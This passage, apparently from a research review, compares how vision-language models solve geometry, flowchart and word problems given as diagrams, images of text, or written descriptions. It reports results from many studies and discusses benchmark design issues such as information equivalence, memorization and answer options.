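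The test used 240 flowcharts from FlowGen, a public collection, with three questions about each. The questions were about which boxes lead into or out of a given box, what relation connects two boxes, and how many arrows are on the shortest path between two boxes. Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the transcriptions and answered the questions. The last column of the table leaves out 124 questions whose expected answers do not appear in the images.

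| Input | Correct answers out of 720 | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without the 124 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True structure | 627 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Image | 196, with 11 answers missing | 27.2–28.8 | 32.9–34.7 |
| Transcription | 164 | 22.8 | 27.5 |
| Transcription after retries | 169 | 23.5 | 28.4 |

The acquisition gap was −64.3 points and the sufficiency gap was 59.2 points. The model could answer most of the questions once it had the facts in text, so the questions were not too hard for it.

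Zhang and colleagues warn that transcription errors explain only part of the acquisition gap. For 124 questions, the expected answer was "connectedTo", a label in the source file. The image shows only an unlabelled link between the two boxes, so a person could not have read the answer from it either. The model gave the expected label for 123 of these questions when it had the true structure, and for none when it had the image or a transcription. Removing these questions shrinks the gap only from 64 to 57 points. The true structure and the transcriptions also used different formats, which may have made one easier to use than the other.

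Broken output does not explain the gap either. In the first run, 44 of the 240 transcriptions were cut off or malformed. Retrying with more space for output reduced that number to two, but accuracy rose by just 0.7 points. Most transcriptions were therefore well formed but lacked the facts needed to answer the questions, or stated them in a form the solver could not use.

The size of the gap depends on the drawings. In FlowGen, it grew from 38.8 points for charts with at most ten boxes to 85.2 points for charts with 21 to 40. The researchers also generated 541 program flowcharts and logic circuits, about half of them flowcharts with 20 to 40 boxes, and asked for the result of running the program or circuit. On these, the retries brought accuracy from transcriptions close to accuracy from images, and both were near the maximum. There was hardly any gap on 200 charts from another collection,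 QZhou, where the model scored 69.8% from the image, 67.7% from the true structure and 71.0% from its transcription.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the location of an error matters by reversing, deleting or redirecting single arrows in the true structure. The model gave the original answer at most 3.5% of the time when the question depended on the altered arrow, and at least 92.4% of the time when it didn't. The low figure is largely a result of the design, because a relevant change made a different answer correct and the researchers still scored against the original one. Still, the result confirms that the solver works from whatever structure it receives. A transcription with one wrong arrow can therefore be useless for some questions but sufficient for others.

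### What the transcription design can show in geometry

The design also works for geometry because it compares how one solver does on the same problem when given a true description, the model's own transcription or the diagram. Three patterns of results are informative.

| From the true description | From the model's own transcription | From the diagram | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
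| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The geometry is too hard for the model |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model misread the diagram |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The model can read the diagram but reasons worse from it |

A single problem can fall into any row by chance, so the patterns need many problems and repeated attempts.

Where an error falls also matters here. In the circle problem, a transcription could name every point and line correctly but attach 35° to the wrong angle. The score for the whole transcription would barely drop, but the answer would be wrong.

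The problem of the unprinted labels is probably worse in geometry. A description taken from the code that draws the circle would include the fact that AB is a diameter, even if the drawing has no centre dot to show it. A fair comparison needs either a true description limited to what is marked in the drawing or a rule about what solvers may assume.

The FlowGen percentages do not carry over to geometry, because questions about arrows need little reasoning once the solver knows the arrows, whereas a geometry problem may still be hard with a perfect description. Zhang and colleagues interpret a gap only where the model scores at least 70% from the true structure. None of the five models in the ChitraMiti experiment came near 70% from descriptions alone, so we cannot tell from their modality gaps how much of their failure comes from misreading the picture.

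Transcribing the diagram can also help a model solve the problem. *Diagram Formalization Enhanced Multi-Modal Geometry Problem Solver* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to translate a geometry diagram into a formal language, then gives the translation to a second model along with the diagram and the question. On multiple-choice problems, the translation raised the solver's accuracy from 72.95% to 76.19%, and to 77.05% when the solver corrected the translation before using it.

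The translator got the figure's structure (its shapes and the points on each line or circle) entirely right for 72.29% of the diagrams, and the lengths, angles and other relations entirely right for 84.38%, so it got both right for between 57% and 72%. Faulty translations could still help, because the solver also had the diagram and some errors concern facts that a problem does not need. The experiment did not include a run on correct translations, so it does not show how much the solver would have improved with a more accurate reading of the diagrams.

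### The same words as text and as a picture

Lau and colleagues avoided the difficulties of diagrams by printing text problems as images, in black letters on a white background. The picture then contains exactly the same words as the text. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and added a control in which the model first transcribes the image and then solves the problem from its own transcription. This splits the loss into two parts:

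text − image = (text − transcription) + (transcription − image)

Each term is the model's accuracy when given that input. The first bracket is the reading part, which is large if the model cannot transcribe the problem accurately enough to solve it. The second is the remainder, the loss that persists even when the model can produce a usable transcription. The table gives accuracies in percent and the two parts in percentage points.

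| Model | Text | Own transcription | Image | Reading part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 | −2.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.3 | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 | −0.9 | 5.5 |

For all four models, almost all of the loss is in the remainder. Lau and colleagues conclude that the models can read the problems but do not use the same reasoning on images that they use on text.

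They support this with a count of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors. Of its 144 wrong answers from images, 133 (92%) were on problems that it had transcribed correctly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly, so most of its errors had to be on those problems. It also failed about 122 of the 500 problems when it received them as text, so difficulty alone could account for most of the 144. The transcription control is better evidence, but a model that copies text accurately when copying is its only task may read less carefully while it solves a problem, and those reading errors would count towards the remainder.

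### Shorter answers to pictures

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a simpler reason for much of the remainder: many models write out less reasoning when the problem comes as an image. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 617 characters on average when given text and 32 when given an image. In one example, a hiker has covered 6 of 12 miles in two hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour over the whole trail. From the text, the model worked out that she has one hour left and must walk at 6 miles per hour, but from the image it wrote only "12".

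The researchers then added the sentence "Please think step-by-step" to the image itself. They tested six open models this way on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. They also had models transcribe the image and then, in a separate step, solve the problem from the transcription. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Model | Text | Image | Image with the added sentence | Transcription, then solution |
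|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01 | 42.53 | 70.58 | 87.87 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56 | 30.71 | 86.96 | 94.77 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.79 | 8.11 | 73.24 | 55.12 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30 | 95.30 | 95.53 | 94.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.83 | 96.51 | – | 68.16 |

InternVL3-8B scored 35.5 points lower when it received the text as an image, and adding a single sentence recovered 28.1 of those points. That sentence did not help the model read the words, so most of the loss must have come from what the model did after reading them.

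The remaining 7.4-point gap is not a clean measure of how much the image still lowers accuracy, because Sun and colleagues did not add the same sentence to the text version. InternVL3-8B scored higher from its own transcription than from the original text, so 78.01% was not the best it could do with words. The problem is clearer with Pixtral-12B, which scored 3.79% from text, where its answers averaged only 115 characters, and 73.24% from an image that included an instruction to reason. The researchers also note that the runs with and without the sentence differed in rendering and settings.

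GPT-5.2 solved the problems equally well from text and image, but its score fell to 68.16% when it had to transcribe the image first. An inability to read the images cannot explain the drop, since it scored 96.51% when it answered from them directly. In a separate check, two smaller models followed the answer instructions printed in the image instead of copying the text in 15 of 300 transcription attempts. GPT-5.2 may have done something similar. A model can therefore do badly on a transcription control for reasons unrelated to reading, and the control would then overstate how many of its errors come from misreading the image.

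Changing the font also shifted accuracy by as much as 38 points, and a handwriting font did the most harm. In a sample of 300 items in that font, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B got only 0.9 to 6.1% of words wrong when copying the text. How accurately a model copied a problem was not significantly related to whether it answered correctly.

### Newer models and pictured words

Lau and colleagues found smaller losses in newer models on the same 500 problems. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.6 Flash all scored between 95.9% and 97.0% from text and lost only 2.1 to 2.8 points when the problems came as images. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the losses were 10.1, 8.3 and 4.2 points. Scores near 100% leave little room for a gap, so the harder questions are the better test. This comparison has no transcription control, so the losses could come from misreading the images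 or from failing to reason from them.

In *VisTIRA*, Khaki, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model convert 5,000 mathematics problems into typeset pages. They also tried replacing each image with a transcription by DeepSeek-OCR, a separate program that reads text in images, and giving the model being tested both the image and the transcription.

| Model | Text | Image | Transcription only | Image and transcription |
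|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 79.94 | 73.94 | 77.49 | 76.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 64.19 | 58.77 | 58.80 | 63.89 |

Khaki and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that the gap is smaller in larger models. GPT-5 lost 6.0 points and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 5.4. GPT-5's loss is slightly smaller only as a share of the text score, at 7.5% against 8.4%. Both losses are far below the 35.5 points that InternVL3-8B lost on GSM8K.

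The transcription recovered more than half of GPT-5's loss. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained nothing from the transcription alone but recovered almost all of its loss when it also had the image. The program and the model evidently made different mistakes in reading the diagrams, so the model could use each source to correct the other.

### How far pictured words stand in for diagrams

A printed problem has one correct transcription, which a model can produce by copying symbols in order. A diagram has no such order, so to transcribe the circle drawing, a model has to decide which lines, angles and relations to mention and match the label 35° to the two lines that enclose the angle. The four models in the first experiment by Lau and colleagues copied between 90% and 97% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, while Qwen3.5-122B's transcriptions of flowcharts led to right answers less than a quarter of the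 time. A small reading part on pictured words therefore doesn't show that a model would also read diagrams well.

The tendency to skip steps is more likely to carry over, since it seems to depend on whether the model receives an image. That would help explain why training on word problems shown as images raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MathVerse's vision-dominant version as well as on the vision-only version, which also puts the words in the image.

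Forbidding written reasoning, as ChitraMiti does, removes the difference in answer length between text and image inputs, but it also hides what a model could have worked out from the diagram in several steps.

### Questions that require only looking

Researchers can also test reading directly with questions that anyone who sees the diagram can answer at once. *VisOnlyQA* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains such questions about geometric figures, charts, chemical structures and 3D shapes. A typical question asks whether a figure contains a triangle ABC, or which of five values is closest to the size of an angle. The set has 900 questions on figures from existing benchmarks and 700 on computer-generated ones.

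GPT-4o answered 48.8% of the questions on existing figures correctly, compared with 34.2% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the 23 models, scored 79.0%, and people scored 93.5%. On the generated figures, which contain more points and lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.4% and people scored 95.0%. The models had to answer without written reasoning.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.0% of the 900 questions on existing figures correctly, or 711 questions. Only 300 of the 900 concern chemistry and charts, so the model must have solved at least 411 of the 600 geometry questions. That is 68.5%, where guessing would give 35%. Kamoi and colleagues' description of the model as close to guessing on most tasks with geometric shapes therefore cannot be right for the existing figures. It may fit the generated figures, where the score is much lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and the strongest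 models of late 2026 may not share its weaknesses.

In *Euclid*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built Geoperception, a test for geometry alone. They turned the known facts about each of 1,584 textbook diagrams into questions. The table gives average scores in percent for three commercial models from 2024. The first column is a baseline from GPT-4o mini, which received the questions without the diagrams.

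| Task | No diagram | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which points lie on a line | 1.4 | 16.4 | 25.4 | 24.4 |
| Which points lie on a circle | 2.6 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| Whether an angle is acute or obtuse | 59.9 | 55.6 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| Which of two lines is longer | 51.4 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 79.1 |
| Which lines are perpendicular | 0.2 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 38.8 |
| Which lines are parallel | 0.0 | 60.3 | 63.9 | 76.7 |
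| Reading a marked length or angle | 0.0 | 44.7 | 66.3 | 52.2 |
| Average | 16.5 | 49.7 | 51.3 | 57.0 |

None of the ten models in the study beat the baseline without diagrams at telling acute angles from obtuse ones, even though the researchers had left out angles within ten degrees of a right angle. None reached 30% at identifying which points lie on a line.

The scoring makes the second result look somewhat worse than it is. If two points lie on a line, a model gets half a point for naming one of them and nothing for naming both and adding a wrong one. The published example asks for "the point" on line YB when two points, D and G, lie on it, so the wording encourages an incomplete answer. But a model that always named one correct point would score at least 50% on lines with two points, so the wording explains only part of the low scores.

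Training can improve this kind of reading. Zhang and colleagues trained small models only on computer-generated figures, starting with simple shapes and moving on to harder ones. On average, these models beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on the textbook diagrams. The order mattered, because the models learned some tasks this way that they had failed to learn from the hard figures alone.

Later benchmarks separate kinds of misreading more finely. In *GeoBench* (2025), the model picks the one true statement about a figure from four options. If the figure shows AB = 6, the wrong options may include AB = 4, which tests whether the model reads the number correctly, or AY = 9, which tests whether it accepts a point Y that is not in the figure. Other questions test relations between lines in the same way. *Enhancing Geometric Perception in VLMs via Translator-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GeoPerceive,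 a test on points, lines and circles. A program writes each figure in a small formal language and then draws it, so the correct reading is known exactly without anyone labeling the figures.

Low scores on such tests show that a model misreads figures, but not that misreading causes its failures on full problems. The text of a problem often repeats the facts in the figure, and misreading a line does no harm if the solution doesn't use it. To link misreading to a failure, researchers would have to ask the model about the specific facts in the diagram that its failed solution needed.

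### Facts that reach the model but go unused

Kamoi and colleagues noticed that models with the same vision encoder read figures better when they had a larger language model, although the questions needed no reasoning. They suspect that the encoder supplies more visual information than the language model can use. Researchers test this with probes, which are small classifiers or regressions trained to predict a known fact from a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain the fact, whether or not the model uses it.

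For example, Yoshida and colleagues used a probe to recover the arrow directions that Qwen3-VL-8B could not name. Their pilot also showed how a probe can mislead. A probe for the colour of node A scored almost perfectly on some parts of the image because it detected whatever colour was there, whether or not it belonged to A. The researchers added diagrams with no node A to the training data, so that the probe had to locate the node first.

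They also report accuracy at the best position in the image, which favours the probe. With 200 test diagrams and two possible answers, guessing at one position gives 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the best of several hundred positions could reach about 60% by luck. To test whether the model uses these signals, Yoshida and colleagues corrupted the hidden states where the probes did best. This changed the model's answers for several of the 11 features they studied, so the signals had contributed to those answers.

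*GeoDANO* (2025) used probes to test vision encoders on geometry diagrams, without a language model. The encoders captured which shapes a figure contains but not the angle between two lines, which the probe had to choose from values between 15 and 75 degrees in steps of five. A language model cannot recover an angle that its encoder does not capture. This may matter less than it seems in school problems, because a printed number usually gives the size of an angle, and solvers should not measure the drawing. Matching that number to the right pair of lines matters more.

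In three-dimensional scenes, some facts reach the language model and go unused, while others seem never to arrive in usable form. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), models failed to judge how steeply a textured surface slants. Yet a probe on the image vectors of one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, predicted one measure of the slant almost perfectly (R² = 0.988, where 1 is perfect) and another fairly well (0.828). In *CueClash* (2026), a probe also recovered far more of a scene's layout than the model's own map of it showed. But in *SpatialProbe* (2026), probes on 18 models recovered the geometry of objects only slightly better than chance. More flexible probes, which can also find facts stored in less direct form, did no better.

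Changing a model's internal states is a stronger test than reading them. Lau and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on pictured word problems, and its accuracy on the pictured MATH-500 problems rose from 70.9% to 82.4%. They then copied only the trained model's image representations into the untrained model, which reached 75.2%. Better representations thus accounted for 4.3 of the 11.5 points gained, and the rest presumably came from changes in how the language model uses them.

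Sun and colleagues trained the same model to respond to images of GSM8K problems with its own text solutions, and varied which part they trained. Accuracy on images rose from 30.71% to 92.72% when they trained only the language model, and to 85.29% when they trained only the vision encoder. The first result implies that the original encoder already supplied nearly everything the language model needed. But training either part repaired most of the loss, so a successful repair does not by itself show where the fault was.

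In an example from Kang and colleagues, a model had to say which line in a diagram crosses BD at the point E. Its early layers gave weight to the point C, which was correct, and its later layers shifted towards the line AF, a plausible but wrong answer. Attention shows which parts of the input a model weighs, not what it concludes from them, but the gain from steering attention back to the relevant corners and lines suggests that such shifts cause some of the misreadings.

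## Limits shared by these comparisons

Many of the studies compare accuracy with and without the diagram, but models that use diagrams very differently can get equal scores. Suppose three models attempt the same problems, and each diagram contains the same facts as its description. The *blind* model ignores every diagram. The *balanced* model reads diagrams and descriptions equally well and draws on both. The *fallback* model reads diagrams as well as the balanced model but uses them only when it has no description. Each model fails 30% of the problems because the geometry is too hard for it. Their results, in percent and percentage points, are as follows.

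| Model | Question-only | Diagram-only | Description-only | Combined | Diagram gain | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 10 | 10 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Balanced | 10 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallback | 10 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

All three models have a diagram gain of zero. The diagram-only score identifies the blind model, which does no better with the diagram than with the question alone. The table doesn't distinguish the balanced model from the fallback model, and only problems whose diagram and text conflict can do so. When the two give different values for an angle, the fallback model always answers from the text, while the balanced model sometimes answers from the diagram or points out the conflict. The blind model also always answers from the text, so a conflict test can't replace the diagram-only condition.

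Even a conflict test can fail to distinguish the fallback model from a model that reads both sources but always trusts the text, because the two give the same answers. Only a report of the conflict would show that the second model had read the diagram. Real models are also less simple than these three. The balanced model gains nothing from the diagram because all its failures come from the geometry. If it sometimes misread one source, it could use the other to correct the mistake, and its diagram gain would be positive.

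Information theory has the same difficulty in separating the balanced and fallback models. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) uses a method that splits what an image and a text reveal about an answer into four parts:

*Total* = shared + image-only + text-only + joint

The joint part is available only from the text and image together. Adding an image to a text contributes the image-only and joint parts, while an image on its own contributes the shared and image-only parts. If we treat accuracy as a rough measure of information, the diagram adds nothing to the text for any of the three models, so their image-only and joint parts are zero. The blind model has no shared part either. For the other two models, the diagram's whole contribution is shared, and we cannot tell from its size whether a model used the text or the diagram.

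Equal scores are even less informative when they are low, because a model that fails most problems in every condition has little accuracy to lose. *When Prompts Become Pixels* (2026) compares typed questions with questions printed in the image. DeepEyes-7B had the smallest average loss in accuracy of the models tested, but it solved only 26.6% of the problems in MATH-Vision even with typed questions.

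### Making sure both versions contain the same facts

Four common faults stop a diagram and its description from being information-equivalent. The table shows each fault in the circle problem, its effect on the two differences, and a way to detect it.

| Fault | Example | Modality gap | Diagram gain | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The description omits a fact | It does not mention that AB is a diameter | Too small | Too large | A solver that has not seen the diagram or the answer tries to solve the problem from the description |
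| The description adds a derived fact | It gives angle ACB as 90 degrees | Too large | Too small | Someone traces every statement to a mark in the drawing |
| The description picks out the relation that matters | It calls ABC "a triangle in a semicircle" | Too large | Too small | Someone who has not seen the question writes the description |
| The diagram implies a fact it does not license | The angle at C looks right, but no mark says so | Too small | Too large | Researchers redraw the figure out of scale and keep its labels |

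**Omitted facts.** The most reliable way to avoid omissions is to produce both the diagram and the description from one list of facts. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* does this for the 926 geometry problems of MathLens. The problems come from FormalGeo-7K, a collection written in a formal language, whose software has verified that the facts listed for each problem are enough to derive the answer. One program turns each fact into a sentence, such as "Segment AB is equal in length to segment CD", and into an equation that the coordinates of the points must satisfy. Another program draws the figure from the coordinates. Verified facts can still produce a bad diagram, however. The researchers checked the problems by hand and kept only 56%, rejecting about 42% because the diagram was invalid or hard to read.

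Most benchmarks have no such list, so a language model has to write the descriptions. *Edit, Don't Imitate* (Ye, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used Muse Spark, a Meta model, to describe the diagrams of Geometry3K. Muse Spark received the diagram, the question and the correct answer, and had to confirm that the answer followed from its description and the question alone. This check is weak, because a model that has seen the diagram and the answer can easily overlook a fact missing from the description. A separate solver given only the description and the question would be better, although it could also fail because the problem is too hard.

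**Derived facts.** The instructions to Muse Spark ruled out derived values, and the researchers screened the descriptions for the exact answer. In the circle problem, the screen would catch "55 degrees" but not "angle ACB measures 90 degrees", which is half of the solution. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro split each reference description into single facts and checked how many of them another description contained. Descriptions by the small model Qwen3-VL-2B contained 56.7% of the facts, and those by Qwen3-VL-8B contained 68.7%. This score falls when a description omits facts but not when it adds them. Researchers could detect derived facts better by reversing the comparison and checking each fact in a description against a list of what the drawing marks.

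A description can do part of the solving without containing any derived number, by stating a relation that the solution depends on. In one Geometry3K problem, a right triangle has a side labelled 32 and an angle of 60 degrees, and the task is to find side *y*. A model took 32 for one of the short sides and answered 32√3. The correct answer is 16, because 32 is the hypotenuse and *y* is the short side next to the 60-degree angle. The reference description states that the hypotenuse has length 32, the fact the model got wrong. With reference descriptions, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on Geometry3K rose from about 46% to 67%. The researchers attribute such gains to perception, but part of the increase may come from descriptions that state these relations.

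A writer who knows the question and the answer is more likely to word a description helpfully. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their flowchart study by having the model transcribe each image without seeing the question. However, such a transcription may leave out something the question needs, so it still requires the check for omissions.

Whether models score higher from text than from images can depend on which quantities the text gives. *CueClash* tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on relations between objects in three-dimensional scenes, such as whether one object lies between two others. The models scored 76 to 86% from images and 99 to 100% from a text that gave the objects' spatial coordinates and numerical definitions of the relations. When the text instead gave exact pixel positions in the image, they scored 80 to 86%. Pixel positions contain roughly the same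 information as the picture, whereas spatial coordinates include depth, which a viewer has to infer from the picture. The gap between text and image scores therefore partly measures how much of this inference the text makes unnecessary.

The wording of a description also affects scores. Kang and colleagues added descriptions of the diagrams to plane geometry problems in MathVerse's vision-dominant version. Descriptions in ordinary language raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 53.7% to 58.6%, while descriptions in a formal language left it at 53.7%. Qwen3-VL-8B gained more from the formal language (4.5 points) than from ordinary language (3.1 points). The two kinds of description may differ in content as well as style, but a score from only one of them is a poor measure of what a model can do with text.

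A figure can appear to show facts that a solver should not rely on. In one MathLens problem, the figure shows an obtuse angle as acute, so a solver who judges it by eye goes wrong. If a model's accuracy falls on such drawings, the model was probably relying on appearance. *Synthesizing Multimodal Geometry Datasets from Scratch* (2026) describes a different precaution, deleting from the question everything a solver can infer from the diagram, including relative positions, intersections and marked equalities. This forces a solver to use the figure, but it is fair only if solvers know which features they may trust.

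Filtering problems by a model's answers can itself introduce bias. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words such as "cards" in text questions with pictures. It kept a question only if Gemini 2.0 Flash solved both the original text and a version with captions in place of the pictures, but did not require the model to solve the version with pictures. Lucky successes therefore helped questions into the set only when they were on the text, which probably makes the gap between text and picture accuracy look larger for models that resemble Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nine models kept the same ranking when the researchers repeated the filtering with GPT-5-mini, but a bias that affects all models would not change a ranking. Their check with people is more convincing, because two annotators picked the intended word for about 90% of the pictures, where guessing would give 25%.

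### Memory and revealing answer options

Suppose a model gets a share *m* of the problems right in every condition, because it remembers them or because the answer options give the answer away. Then

*Measured difference* = (1 − *m*) × difference on the remaining problems.

If a model answers 25% of the problems from memory and the modality gap on the rest is 20 points, the measured gap is 15 points. The measured gain from adding a diagram shrinks in the same way. Memorization therefore leads readers to underestimate both how much diagrams help and how much worse models read diagrams than text.

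The bias is more complicated when a model recognises only the published form of a problem. MathLens tested models on the original diagrams and on its own redrawn versions. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 74.5% from the descriptions, 66.8% from the original diagrams and 61.4% from the redrawn ones, so its modality gap was 7.7 points with the original diagrams and 13.1 with the redrawn ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 1.2 points lower on the redrawn diagrams than on the originals in its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering, and half a point higher without that mode. The researchers suspect that some models know the style of published figures, but the redrawn figures may also be harder to read.

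Tests of whether models rely on memory give conflicting results. *GeoLaux* (2025) used Gemini 3 Pro to change the numbers in 159 geometry problems, and people checked the new versions. The models' scores did not change significantly, and the models almost never gave the old answers. This rules out most simple recall of answers, but the models could still be recalling methods. A model that has learned to subtract the angle from 90 degrees in the circle problem would also succeed after the 35 becomes 50. *DynaSolidGeo* (2025) generates new versions of solid geometry problems, and every model scored lower on these than on the source questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, 20.4 points. The models may have memorized the source questions, but the new versions could also be harder.

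A stronger check for whether models saw the test questions in training changes more than a number in the problem. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) alters both the image and the question so that the correct answer changes, and the researchers tested this method on models they had deliberately trained on test questions. Removing the image is a weaker check. *PISA-Bench* (2025) treats a large drop in accuracy without images as evidence that models had not seen its questions in training. But a model may need the picture to recognise a question it has seen, so the drop does not prove that the questions were new to it.

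Answer options raise scores in all conditions, and they can help most when a model sees only the diagram. If the options for angle ABC are 35, 55, 90 and 145 degrees, a rough look at an accurate drawing is enough to pick 55. The modality gap then looks smaller than it would with open-ended questions. Printed text in the picture can have the same effect, and *MedQA-MM* (2026) reports 65 medical images at high risk of revealing the answer through such text.

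The question-only condition detects much of this, and an options-only test detects more. On the four-option questions of *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which combine text, images and sound, models scored 30.0% when given only the options, about five points above guessing. With the full text but no images or sound, they scored between 34.2% and 47.8%.

A question-only score close to guessing does not prove that a benchmark is free of patterns that let a model answer without seeing the image or video. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) split each test set into parts, trained a text-only model on all but one and tested it on the remaining part. Before this training, the model scored 25.5% on multiple-choice questions about space in videos (VSI-Bench) and 24.2% on MMStar, whose questions were selected to require the image. Guessing would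 score about 25% on both. After training, the model scored 39.1% on VSI-Bench and only 29.5% on MMStar, so the video questions contained patterns that the test before training did not reveal.

Such patterns matter most when researchers train a model on problems from the same generator as the test. Brown and colleagues trained a small video model on 10,000 questions built from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement did not require the video. Geometry benchmarks with computer-generated problems could show the same effect.

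### Short answers and older models

ChitraMiti, NoReGeo and VisOnlyQA restricted written reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues switched off the thinking mode in their flowchart tests. When a model fails in every condition under such limits, both differences move towards zero. Step-by-step prompts usually improve answers. In *Can Reasoning and Image Description Enhance Yes/No Visual Mathematical Understanding?* (2026), they did so for three of four models on yes-or-no questions about mathematical images. The fourth answered without any reasoning despite the prompt.

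Whether reasoning also narrows the modality gap depends on the model. MathLens provides a direct comparison for two models from 2025. Accuracies are in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Thinking mode | Description-only | Diagram-only | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 75.1 | 61.2 | 13.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 84.1 | 64.4 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 79.9 | 69.2 | 10.7 |
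| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 82.3 | 72.7 | 9.6 |

Thinking raised every score, but it helped Claude Sonnet 4 much more with text than with diagrams. Studies outside geometry also disagree about how reasoning affects the gap between text and images. In *TokenSwap*, the average gap across 42 models was 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others. But asking a model to think step by step widened the gap by about three points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed it by about as much for the 8B version. *When Prompts Become Pixels* reports the opposite of the *TokenSwap* average for Qwen3-VL-4B, whose thinking version lost 27.4 points when the question moved into the image, compared with 16.8 for the ordinary version. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) suggests that long reasoning could hurt with images because attention to the image fades as the output grows. Researchers therefore can't predict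 whether banning reasoning will widen or narrow the gap, so they have to test models both ways.

The age of the models affects accuracy more clearly than it affects the gap between image and description. Most of the geometry results come from models of 2024 and 2025, and they probably overstate how often the best models of late 2026 misread a diagram. But some newer models still read text better than pictures. *ChemArgus* (2026) tests seven recent models on chemistry problems with one written description per figure. GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 scored 6.5 to 7.7 points higher with the description, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and MiniMax M3 scored 0.4 to 2.0 points higher with the image. An average gap from older models is therefore a poor guide to any particular new one. Newer models also solve nearly every problem in some school-level sets, which again leaves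 little room for a difference, and their training data may include more of the published benchmarks.

### Whether relying on the description is a defect

A model that gets a complete and true description loses nothing by ignoring the diagram. The text "angle CAB measures 35 degrees" states exactly which angle is meant, while a model reading the diagram can attach a printed 35° to the wrong angle. A person who has read every fact may also have no reason to look at the figure again.

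Text can also be cheaper to process. Zhang and colleagues calculate the average cost of answering *K* questions about one diagram as

*Cost per question* = (tokens for the transcription + tokens for solving all *K* questions) / *K*.

In flowchart tests, solving from a text description took fewer tokens than solving from the image if the description already existed. If a model first had to write the description, the advantage disappeared for a single question. Reusing the description for three questions lowered token use but did not make the answers more accurate. Most geometry problems ask one question about each figure, so the savings depend on someone else having written the description.

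One argument against relying on text is that some problems have no description. A student who photographs a page of homework gives the model a diagram and perhaps one sentence. For that student, the diagram-only score matters, and the blind model's 70% with a description is of no use. Using a photograph may lower accuracy only slightly. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-235B solved 40.85% of their university problems with the original figures and 39.33% with photographed ones, although most of those problems were calculus and needed the figures less.

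The text may also be wrong. Annotators had to correct 3% of the ChitraMiti descriptions in the checked sample, and a user's own summary of a figure could easily contain more mistakes. The fallback model can read diagrams but would repeat every mistake in the text, while a model that compared the text with the diagram could catch some of them.

Relying on the text is therefore a defect only in some uses. The blind model fails whenever nobody has described the figure. The fallback model's reliance on the text is harmless when the description is reliable, but risky when a person or another model wrote it in a hurry. A diagram gain of zero does not distinguish these cases, so it cannot show on its own that a model has a defect.

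### What a stronger test would need

A stronger test would add the following to a simple comparison of scores with and without the diagram. The most useful additions come first.

1. **All four conditions on the same problems.** The diagram-only condition reveals a model that cannot read diagrams, and the question-only condition shows how much it can guess or remember. None of the main geometry benchmarks has all four. MathVerse and ChitraMiti lack the question-only condition, and MathLens reports no score for the diagram and description together.
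2. **One verified list of facts behind both versions.** A program should confirm that the facts are enough for the answer, and the instructions should state what a solver may read from the drawing. The modality gap then reflects the model more than the person who wrote the descriptions.
3. **New problems with open answers.** Researchers can generate new numbers and arrangements for each round of testing, so that memory and answer options no longer shrink the differences.
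4. **Current models that may reason in writing.** Several attempts at each problem would separate the effect of the input from ordinary randomness, and a second run without reasoning would show how much the restriction matters.
5. **Versions in which the text and diagram conflict.** These separate the balanced model from the fallback model, provided that the scoring gives credit for reporting the conflict and that matching versions without a conflict measure false alarms.
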